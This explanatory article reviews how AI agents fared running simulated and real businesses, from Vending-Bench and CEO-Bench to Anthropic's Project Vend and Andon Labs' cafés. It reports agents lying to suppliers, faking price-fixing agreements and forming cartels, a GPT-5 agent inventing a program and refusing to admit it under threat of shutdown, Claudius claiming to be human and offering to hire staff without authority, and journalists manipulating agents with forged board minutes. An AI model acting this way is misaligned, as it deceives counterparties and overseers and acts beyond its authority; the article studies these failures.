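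The agent first searches the web for popular products and nearby wholesalers. It then emails the wholesalers, and another model, GPT-4o, writes their replies using facts about the real companies. The agent orders by email, and the goods arrive a few days later. The agent can't touch the machine, so it instructs a second agent, which stands in for a person on site and can stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each action moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent gets a sales report every morning.

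A formula determines how much customers buy. It uses each product's normal price, normal daily sales and sensitivity to price, and adjusts for the weekday, season, weather and variety on offer. Suppose people buy ten cans a day at the normal price of $2, and each 10 percent added to the price cuts sales by 15 percent. At $2.40, they buy seven. If the agent pays $1 for each can, it earns $10 a day at the lower price and $9.80 at the higher one, so a small pricing mistake has little effect on profit.

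The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its record, but it can store any information in a notepad and two databases. Its score is its final net worth, counting cash and unsold stock. One person also did the task for five hours through a chat window, with no preparation beyond the instructions.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day memory filled |
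|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Sonnet easily beat the person on average, but only three of its five runs increased its net worth, and in the worst run it sold nothing. Backlund and Petersson expect people to vary much less, partly because the person they tested thought bankruptcy very unlikely, though that is only one player's opinion of their own chances. The averages also aren't quite fair to the person, who got through only 67 simulated days, while o3-mini lasted as long as 222.

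### One breakdown in detail

Sonnet's shortest run went wrong after a mistake about a delivery. An order's confirmation email gives an expected delivery date, but the goods may arrive later that day. Sonnet treated the goods as already delivered and told the second agent to stock them, which produced errors. A person would probably have waited or checked again in the afternoon.

Sonnet searched for emergency contacts instead and wrote to a support team that didn't exist. It had also misinterpreted the rules as ending the run after ten days without sales. It then announced that the business had closed. The simulation kept charging $2 a day, and Sonnet reported the fee to the FBI as an "automated cyber financial crime".

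When the program prompted it to continue, Sonnet replied that the business was dead and that only law enforcement could deal with the matter. Later it wrote that the business did not physically exist, and its last message was empty. By its own count, it had lost $24 to the fee and still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

Most of the other breakdowns began with a similar mistake about a delivery. After one such mistake, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and then sent the supplier daily legal threats, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after hundreds of useless replies. It reread a delivery email, noticed the date, had the machine stocked and made some sales.

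In these runs, the model made a small mistake and then interpreted whatever happened next in light of it, much as Gemini did when it searched *Pokémon Blue* for tea. Coherence broke down this way rather than fading gradually, though there are also signs of slower drift. All the main models used their tools much less after about 120 days, and o3-mini had long idle periods. But part of the decline in tool use arose because fewer runs were still going by then.

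### Breakdowns and full memory

Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents broke down when their records outgrew their 30,000-token memory. For nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the memory filled. The two were barely correlated (0.17), so the researchers concluded that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns.

That figure depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro. The correlation for the other eight models is about 0.81. Gemini's average and worst results are identical, which suggests its figures come from a single run. But a high correlation wouldn't prove that a full memory causes breakdowns. A model that writes more per simulated day both fills its memory and reaches the message limit on earlier days, so the two dates could be correlated for that reason alone.

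Haiku stopped selling on day 8 on average, long before its memory filled on day 32, so deleted messages are very unlikely to have caused its failure. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, so a full memory is not enough to stop an agent. Forgetting may still contribute, because the harness keeps deleting old messages every day after the memory fills.

More memory didn't help either. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of memory, and it did worse with more. A crowded context window would explain this better than a lack of facts would. But GPT-4o mini was a weak model even then, and results varied widely between runs. Sonnet wrote long summaries in its notepad every day but never read them.

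So a model can break down even when it still has its full record of events. In ARC-AGI-3, agents did much better once the harness preserved what they had learned. In *Vending-Bench*, however, the agent often had the email it needed but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and a better memory would also have preserved that conclusion.

### A full year, and rival machines

In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' longer and harder version of the test, the agent runs its machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says the score is averaged over five runs and some suppliers are now adversarial. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* says these suppliers may ask unreasonable prices or switch the goods. It also lists customer refunds among the additions and gives the memory limit as 69,000 tokens.

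*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a paper about a harder simulation, reports that Claude Fable 5 turned its $500 into about $5,700 on average. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, so Fable 5 earned less than a tenth of that amount.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in the summer of 2026, and Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That balance isn't directly comparable with Fable 5's score, because rivals take customers away but can also agree to keep prices high.

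The better agents of 2025 were more attentive and persistent. In its best run, Sonnet tracked each product's stock and how fast it sold, noticed that weekends were busier, and kept the same routine throughout. It also sent and read the most emails. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro used email least, and an agent that doesn't write to suppliers soon runs out of stock. GPT-4o mini sold more items on average than the person but ended with less money because it priced them too low.

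Fable 5's average balance in Vending-Bench 2 swings at first, then climbs steadily once the agent has found workable suppliers and products. That pattern would be unlikely if most of the five runs had ended like the one in which Sonnet wrote to the FBI. But a single run like that could go unnoticed in an average, so the average doesn't show whether the runs have become more alike.

### Lies to suppliers and rivals

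Some of the winning agents were dishonest. In the 2026 Arena contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 pretended to join price-fixing agreements while secretly lowering its prices, broke 11 agreements in all, and lied to suppliers. Distill Intelligence reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs.

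In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied customers refunds, as Opus 4.6 had done, while GPT-5.5 used clean tactics and won. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) took this from a post by Sam Altman, who had a reason to publicize it as the head of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5. The result still suggests that an agent could win without cheating, at least against those rivals.

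A final balance doesn't show how much of the profit came from lies rather than good management. Andon Labs could estimate this by rerunning the contest with instructions that forbid deception and seeing how far the balances fall. Even then, the simulation may make lying more profitable than it would be in a real business. Chen and colleagues point out that a language model playing a supplier can reward unrealistic promises. The run also stops after a year, so a cheated supplier has little time to retaliate.

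The agents' lies don't count against their coherence and may even be evidence for it, because an agent that keeps up a false agreement has to remember what it promised while doing something else.

### A software company with a million dollars

*CEO-Bench*, released by researchers at Princeton University in June 2026, gives the agent far more to coordinate. The agent runs a fictional subscription-software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Its score is the cash it has at the end, and the run ends early if its cash falls below zero. The agent writes Python programs that call 34 tools to set prices, buy advertising, fund product development and negotiate with business customers. It can also search a database of 19 tables covering orders, payments, complaints and its own past settings.

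Each customer has a hidden budget and a hidden standard that rises with the price. A customer subscribes if the product seems good enough for its price, and cancels when it no longer does. Competitors keep raising the standard, so a product that satisfies customers in month two may lose them by month six. Spending is immediate, but the income it brings may take weeks to arrive. In the best Fable 5 run, the balance fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before it began to grow.

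The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports results from the paper's June version, in which Fable 5 led with $47.15 million and a simple rule-based program came fourth. The figures are much lower in a July revision, where three models still finished above $1 million in their best runs, but the program beat them all.

| System | Best run, June | Best run, July revision | Bankrupt runs, July revision |
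|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |

The June figure for Fable 5 partly reflects another model's output, because some requests in two of the three runs went to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 refused to continue the other run. These problems don't explain why the scores of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also fell. The program's score stayed the same, so the change must have affected either the agents' side of the test or parts of the simulation that the program never uses, such as negotiations and promotions.

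The program doesn't use a language model. It sets fixed prices, spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for a single customer group and $750 a day on advertising to that group, and adjusts computing capacity to demand. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the program on the same simulated market that the agents faced and kept the best. The program also takes the most effective advertising channel from a table in the simulator that the agents can't see, so they have to work out the best channel from sales records. Still, its success shows that a simple strategy can work in this market if it is kept up for 500 days, and no agent matched it.

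On this harder task, a strong model's results can still vary widely between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.31 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. All three runs used the same random seed, so the difference came mostly from the agent's own choices rather than market luck. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but even its best run lost more than 60 percent of the starting money.

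### Bad management or lost coherence?

Chen and colleagues conclude that most models struggle to sustain a coherent strategy over time, but their shorter test complicates that conclusion. When they cut the simulation to 50 days and told the agents so, every model they tested still finished with less than it started with. If length were the main problem, the models should have done much better in the shorter run. Fifty days may be too short for investments to pay off, although The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 made a profit over 50 days in the June version.

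The stronger agents also differed from the weaker ones in ways that had more to do with analysis than coherence. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put more of their advertising money into the channels that worked best, and they forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately. Fable 5 spent 88 percent of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups, which competitors find harder to copy, while Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run, spent 11 percent. Opus 4.7 didn't melt down when things went badly, but its consistent plan of cutting spending, waiting and protecting its cash was a poor one.

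Poor memory is harder to rule out as a cause of failure here than in *Vending-Bench*. At the start of each simulated week, the harness clears everything except the instructions and a memory file that the agent edits. The agent can look up its past actions in the database, but not its reasons for them unless it wrote those down. Codex has the two memory settings that helped GPT-5.6 Sol so much in ARC-AGI-3, yet the model ran the company worse in Codex than in the harness that cleared its context every week. Fable 5 also did worse in Claude Code. Both agents took fewer turns per simulated day in those tools, and Chen and colleagues suspect that instructions written for software engineering were the cause. The comparison shows that other features of a harness can outweigh better memory, but it doesn't show that better memory is useless.

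Competition makes the task harder. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor from the simulation, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) had eight model-run companies share one market for 500 days. To separate skill from luck, they compared each agent with a standard strategy running the same company under the same economic conditions. Most agents had negative average returns, and an agent's gains sometimes coincided with losses for the market as a whole.

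### What the simulations leave out

By the fall of 2026, researchers had also built simulated supermarkets and online stores. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending simulation, reviews them and points out that a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent that goes broke may have panicked, misjudged demand or overpaid a supplier in the first week, and its bank balance would look the same in each case. Backlund and Petersson learned most from reading the agents' messages.

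All these markets are simpler than real ones. *CEO-Bench* reduces a product to a single quality score and leaves out legal compliance, security and fundraising. In *Vending-Bench*, a mixed-up delivery is about the worst that can happen, and the agent can try again the next day. Failure under such easy conditions is therefore strong evidence of a weakness, but a profit does little to show that the agent could run a real business.

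The most important difference between the first *Vending-Bench* and Anthropic's office shop may be that the simulated buyers never write to the owner. They respond to prices, weekdays and the weather, but they can't plead for a discount, make up a story or order something as a joke. The employees who used Anthropic's shop could talk to the shopkeeper whenever they liked.

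## Anthropic's office shop, Project Vend

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop's first month or so, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran it under the name Claudius. Andon Labs, which had just released *Vending-Bench*, built the system.

### How the shop worked

Under its instructions, Claudius owned a vending machine and had to make a profit by stocking it with popular products from wholesalers. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions also stated that Claudius was a digital agent and that staff at Andon Labs would restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee.

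Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. It also had an email tool for requesting physical work and writing to wholesalers, but the tool couldn't send real emails. Andon Labs posed as the wholesalers without telling Claudius.

Claudius did some things well. When an employee suggested taking advance orders for unusual items, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service to take them. It also refused requests for harmful goods. According to Lewis-Kraus's *What Is Claude?*, these included methamphetamine and medieval weapons.

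### The mistakes and the money

Another employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a metal so dense that a small block is surprisingly heavy. Colleagues joined in, and Claudius ordered about 40 cubes, according to TIME. It had quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and it sold most of them at a loss.

| Other mistakes | Amount |
|---|---|
| Didn't take up an offer for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink | $100 offered, $15 to buy online |
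| Sold Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator that had it for free | $3.00 a can |
| Raised only one price in response to high demand | Sumo Citrus, from $2.50 to $2.95 |
| Gave discounts and free goods on request | Up to 100 percent off |
| Told customers to pay into an account it had made up | Not reported |

Employees often got discounts by appealing to fairness, for example by complaining that a colleague had a code and they didn't. Some invented codes. One employee questioned the 25 percent discount for Anthropic staff, since they were 99 percent of the customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and later announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

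The shop started with $1,000. According to the blog AI Weirdness, Anthropic's chart shows the shop's net worth falling to about $850, rising slowly to $900 and then dropping sharply to $750. TIME puts the final figure at just under $800. The chart runs from March 13 to April 17, 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*.

Lewis-Kraus reports that the cubes reduced the shop's net worth by 17 percent in one day in April. If the shop was worth about $900 that morning, the cubes cost it roughly $150, more than half its total loss. Without them, it would have finished about $100 down, and the Irn-Bru sale would have recovered $85 of that. With so little money involved, one office joke could decide the result, so the individual mistakes are better evidence than the final balance.

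### The claim to be a person

On March 31, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. It also claimed to have called Andon Labs' main office, but co-founder Axel Backlund replied that the company didn't have one.

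The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security, also invented, where it learned that someone had modified it, as an April Fools' joke, to believe it was a person. It gave employees this explanation and went back to normal.

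Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. The episode resembles the breakdowns in *Vending-Bench*, where one false belief led to others. Claudius recovered through another false belief, not by checking the facts. It is unlikely that Claudius had forgotten it was a digital agent, because this was in its instructions, which a harness normally includes in every call.

AI Weirdness offers a more general explanation, that a language model is doing something like improvised theater and follows its instructions only while that is the most likely continuation of the script. In most writing, a shop owner who signs contracts and argues with suppliers is a person, so a model could easily slip into that role. This explanation is plausible but hard to test on a single incident. The incident is also not good evidence that the model had a settled belief about what it was, since its claim to be human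 disappeared within a day or so.

### Which explanation fits which mistake

Besides missing tools and excessive helpfulness, Anthropic named learning and memory as substantial challenges. Each of these explanations fits only some of the mistakes.

The metal cubes are the best example of a mistake that missing records could explain. Claudius had no display of what each item had cost, so it could price goods below cost without any warning. But it had a search tool, which it had used to find suppliers of Dutch chocolate milk, and it quoted prices for the cubes without using it. Both a cost display and a habit of checking costs would have helped.

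Claudius may have invented a plausible payment account because the real details had dropped out of its context window, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they had. Claudius may have brought back the discount codes because it no longer had access to its plan to end them, or it may still have had the plan and granted the next request anyway.

Claudius's response to the Irn-Bru offer looks like poor judgment. Helpfulness can't explain it, since a shopkeeper who wanted to please would have ordered the drink. Nor can helpfulness explain the Coke Zero decision, which Claudius didn't change even after a customer pointed out the problem. Claudius didn't need special software to decide better in either case.

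Claudius's helpfulness explains the discounts and free goods much better. Customers asked for them, and it agreed even when it could see a price. It did refuse the requests for weapons, so its training had evidently taught it to turn down dangerous requests but not bad deals.

### Too much helpfulness in other shops

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Agents based on six different models had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods to over 500 people. None had made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in. The report calls all the agents "very sycophantic", so the problem wasn't limited to one model.

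In one case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1. A customer who saw nothing worth buying asked to purchase credit for later, and the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A second customer wanted to take this offer a thousand times. The agent first proposed $1,000 of credit for $1,000, but when the customer asked it to "do the math correctly", it agreed to $50,000 of credit. It then let the customer use the new credit to pay the $1,000. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. It estimated that the goods it had sold would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. Eventually it asked Andon Labs for advice and canceled the orders.

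The second customer was pushing for a better deal, but the first had asked only for credit. The agent came up with the fifty-to-one ratio itself when it applied its $1 price to something that is already money. Even a shopkeeper who badly wanted to be liked would have noticed that mistake. Andon Labs also blames both a lack of general reasoning and the wish to please.

Reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking whether its plans were feasible often got it back on track. This is consistent with excessive helpfulness being the problem, but a reminder would also help an agent that had stopped following the goal for other reasons, because it repeats the goal at the end of a long record.

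Andon Labs also attributes nearly all its agents' deceptions to a wish to please, which is less convincing. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled an Amazon shopping cart. When an Andon Labs employee accused it of lying, it gave a name for the program and a list of its inputs. An agent that only wanted to please would surely have confessed, but this one didn't admit that the program didn't exist even when the employee threatened to replace it or shut it down.

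### New models, tools and colleagues

In December, Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) described the changes since the spring. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 had replaced the original model. San Francisco had a second machine, and new shops had opened in New York and London.

Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, and its stock list always showed what each item had cost. It could check prices and delivery times in a web browser, set itself reminders and collect payment before ordering. When someone asked for a new product, it also had to research the price and delivery time before answering. This tended to make prices higher and waits longer, but the answers were more realistic.

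Anthropic also added two agents. Clothius designed and ordered custom goods such as T-shirts. Seymour Cash was Claudius's chief executive and set it targets, such as selling 100 items in a week.

The business did much better. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of the shops' combined weekly results, with heavy losses in April and May and a profit every week from October. Stress balls with Anthropic's logo sold best and had a profit margin of over 40 percent, while hats with the shop's own brand sold at a 50 percent loss. Some tungsten cubes became profitable, which was easier after Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them.

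### Why the profits came

After Seymour Cash arrived as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up revenue entirely. Claudius often asked Seymour Cash to approve lenient treatment for a customer. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred of these requests but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic gives no dollar totals, so the shop may still have given away less than before.

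Seymour Cash granted most requests for leniency, even though they came from Claudius and not directly from customers. This is some of the best evidence for the helpfulness explanation. The two agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found they shared many weaknesses. They sometimes chatted all night, drifting into messages about "eternal transcendence". In one businesslike message, Seymour Cash set a revenue target of $15,000 and understated the amount still to earn by about $64. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Seymour Cash, its chief executive.

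Anthropic counts the compulsory procedures among the changes that helped most, and compares them to the checklists that stop employees from making common mistakes. If the procedures did help that much, part of the trouble in the first phase was that Claudius, which could already search the web, didn't use the tools it had. But Anthropic also improved the research tools, so it is unclear how much the procedures helped on their own.

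By the time of Andon Labs' August report, at least one deployment had a chief executive and agents running on Sonnet 4, but no machine had made a meaningful profit, so a newer model and a chief executive were not enough. Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, just before the run of profitable weeks, and may have helped as much as the procedures did. Anthropic also used firmer prompts against discounts, which its employees had grown tired of requesting.

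### Onions, wages and a false election

The improved shop still made mistakes that a cautious owner would have avoided. A product engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the price rose, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it fell, the engineer would pay the shop. Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts in the United States, and Seymour Cash canceled the plan.

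Few human shopkeepers will have heard of that law, so the agents can hardly be faulted for not knowing it. Their business sense is easier to criticize. The engineer was going to buy the onions elsewhere, so the shop would only have been betting on the price, with nothing to sell and no fee to earn. At $0.80 a pound, it would have owed $60.

When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote among employees on a name for the chief executive agent, someone claimed that an entire part of the organization had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir, a member of staff, was now the actual chief executive. The people running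 the project had to reverse the decision.

The false election shows that an agent can be too trusting as well as too helpful. An overly trusting agent believes a false statement and then acts reasonably on it, whereas an overly helpful one grants a request even though it can see that it will lose money. Firmer instructions about profit should help with excessive helpfulness, but an overly trusting agent needs a way to check what people say. For example, Andon Labs found that its Slack connection showed agents only a user's name, so people copied an employee's profile and persuaded an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No sale went through, because a human had to approve the purchase.

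### Journalists against the shopkeeper

In November 2025 Anthropic let *The Wall Street Journal* try both versions of the shop in its newsroom. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, described the three-week trial in an article that To Vima republished. The machine, a cabinet with a refrigerator attached, had no locks or sensors, so Claudius had only the information people gave it.

The first version of Claudius, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was strict while only a few people could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One sent more than 140 messages and persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, after which it declared that everything would be free for a day. When another cited a made-up company rule and told it to stop charging, Claudius set all its prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them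 away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red.

After a week, Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash took over. They ended the free offer, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced a forged document stating that the business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newsroom, along with minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. In the minutes, the board suspended Seymour Cash's powers and all profit-making sales. The two agents discussed the papers, accepted them and made everything free again.

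Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have failed because its context window had filled up, which made it easier to lose track of goals and rules. That could explain why it gave in after 140 messages. It explains less well why the agents accepted the forged papers, which gave them a new reason to stop charging. A simple test would be to show the same papers to a fresh copy of the system. If it accepted them too, a full context window could not be the main cause. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team responsible, also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions sold to customers.

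In Anthropic's offices, by contrast, the second version was making a profit every week that fall. Much of the difference was probably because Anthropic's employees had lost interest in tricking Claudius, while the journalists had just started trying.

AI Weirdness expects the problem to last, because a language model can't tell which script is the real one. A later trial provides limited evidence against this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tested Vendo, a newer Andon Labs agent assigned to buy supplies for a conference. One forged a letter on hotel stationery to make a request look official, and Vendo rejected it. But the staff had been asking for things like firearms and marijuana, and even the first Claudius refused requests of that kind. A forged letter about discounts would have been a harder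 test.

Vendo had more trouble keeping track of its work. With dozens of requests arriving at once, it lost several orders and recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. These mistakes look like failures of memory or coherence rather than of helpfulness.

### What the trial can show

A single case in a field trial is enough to show that a failure is possible. An agent willing to sell a Cybertruck for $1 isn't ready to run a business alone, and we can conclude that without a control group. Lukas Petersson, Backlund's co-founder, said in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that simulated tests miss how AI behaves under real economic and social pressure. The onion contract supports this, since probably nobody would have written it into a simulation.

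The trial provides much weaker evidence about why the shop improved. The model, tools, procedures and prompts all changed within a few months, and Anthropic acknowledges that the two phases were not clearly separated. Anthropic had machines in several places, so it could have required the procedures in some shops and not in others, then swapped them after a month, to test their effect.

Andon Labs reports that people usually tried to fool each of its agents several times a day, and accepts that this makes the trials less realistic. An ordinary shop would face fewer such attempts, so the early losses probably exaggerate how badly an agent would do there. The later profits may overstate how well it would do, because they came after the staff had lost interest in fooling the agent, and an ordinary shop would always have new customers who still wanted to. No human ran the shop under the same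 conditions, so nobody knows how many discounts a new employee would have given to colleagues who pleaded all day.

Petersson, who runs the company that builds these systems, said in June 2026 that after six months the office machine was doing so well that it had become boring, and doubted that people could do much better. Petersson gave no figures. Even if the claim is true, it covers only a refrigerator in an office where staff know an AI is in charge and Andon Labs does the physical work. The cafés and stores that Andon Labs opened to the public in 2026 were a harder test.

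## AI-run cafés and online businesses in 2026

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an AI agent running on Google's Gemini. Mona hired the baristas, ordered supplies and sent instructions over Slack, while the baristas made and served the coffee. Unlike Anthropic's office shop, whose customers worked in the same building, the café had to attract strangers who could easily buy coffee elsewhere.

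Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details for itself. Mona handled the paperwork well, setting up electricity and internet, getting permits for outdoor seating and opening accounts with wholesalers. The café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labor authorities, according to Lichtenberg.

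Hiring also went smoothly. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that the job advertisement disclosed in its first line that an AI was doing the hiring. About 30 people applied, some with doctorates. Mona passed over the applicants with doctorates and interviewed Kajetan Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years.

The café spent its money quickly. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reported in May that it had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of at least $21,000. Much of the spending was on one-time setup costs, so the balance at that point was not a good measure of Mona's management. In June a screen on the café's wall showed 18,486 kronor (about $1,700) left of 300,000 (about $28,000). The starting sums differ, perhaps because Andon Labs added money in between.

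### Gloves, eggs and canned tomatoes

Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, along with 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona also buying 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and named it the "Hall of Shame".

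Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, suspects that Mona repeated old orders because they had dropped out of its context window. This would explain the napkins and gloves if they came in several deliveries. If Mona bought all 3,000 gloves at once, it had misjudged how many a small café needs, and a longer context window would not have helped.

Mona's mistake with the eggs was more likely a failure to apply what it knew than a result of forgetting. Mona might have lost track of what equipment the kitchen had, but the staff then told it that they couldn't cook the eggs, so that fact was in its latest messages. It suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Gemini's training data must also have included plenty of warnings about heating eggs in their shells. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake with rotten food in *NetHack*.

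The canned tomatoes are even harder to blame on poor memory. Mona remembered that fresh tomatoes kept spoiling and bought cans because they would last longer, but it overlooked what the tomatoes were for. Poor memory may or may not explain the late bread orders, since an agent can miss a deadline by forgetting it or by failing to plan around it.

None of these purchases can have cost much compared with the $16,000 or more that was gone by May. They are useful evidence of how Mona made decisions, but the café would still have been losing money without them.

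### A stricter manager

By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 to see how differently it would run the café. Grzelczak told Nextgov/FCW that the earlier Mona had been relaxed and open to ideas. The GPT-5.5 version checked the stock down to the individual box. It asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some.

Careful stock checks should prevent the duplicate orders that Hanna Petersson described. Yet on the day of the reporter's visit, most of the menu was unavailable, and Mona hadn't ordered any cinnamon buns. It had about $1,700 left and may have been saving money, or it may have failed to order. One barista's impressions and one bad day are too little evidence to judge which model managed better, especially since the account was nearly empty when GPT-5.5 took over.

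Two other mistakes show different weaknesses, though it is unclear which model made them. Mona booked an event for 150 people and didn't tell the staff. It also scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. Mona may have forgotten the event, but the delivery looks more like a failure to imagine what would happen when the driver reached the locked café.

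Grzelczak also beat Mona at chess, because Mona lost track of the pieces after a few moves and gave up. If Mona had no board to look at, it was playing blindfold chess, which most people can't do either, so the loss is weaker evidence of bad memory than it seems.

The café was still losing money in the fall. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. If each purchase brought in 80 kronor, ten would bring in 800 kronor, too little to pay one barista for a full day, even before rent or coffee beans.

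By November the main problem was a lack of customers, which a perfect record of past orders would not have solved. Mona may have contributed, since people who find half the menu missing may not come back. But the location, the competition and the fading novelty could have had the same effect under any manager, and no human manager has run the café for comparison.

### A shop where customers haggle

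Andon Labs also opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, in April. Its agent, Luna, chose the stock, prices, opening hours, suppliers and two workers. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so their jobs don't depend only on the agent's decisions.

Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes a shop that sells books, candles, granola and chocolate bars and feels normal at first, though its selection seems slightly off. Luna had spent about $13,000 by the end of April, but without sales figures, that doesn't show whether the shop was doing well.

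The employee at the register said that the most consistent thing customers did was ask Luna for a discount. This is a little surprising, because ordinary shoppers have less reason than Anthropic's staff to test an AI. But customers have to call Luna to complete a purchase, because Andon Labs wants them to experience buying from an AI, and people who would never haggle over a marked price may well try it when they are talking to an AI.

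Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Lichtenberg that agents do better with simpler businesses, and that vending machines are still among the businesses they run best. A café or a shop also involves contractors, employees and city regulators, who each know things the agent finds out only by asking, such as who has the key.

### Fifteen online businesses

Online businesses avoid most of these physical problems. On December 5, 2026, Andon Labs published the results of a test in which three frontier models each started five such businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could also create more agents. They launched the businesses on November 30 and ran them for 77 hours.

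The agents had to come up with their own ideas, within four rules. They couldn't contact strangers to offer their services, had to make refunds easy, had to deliver within 24 hours, and couldn't sell anything a customer could get just by asking a chatbot. The last rule excluded much of what a language model can easily produce.

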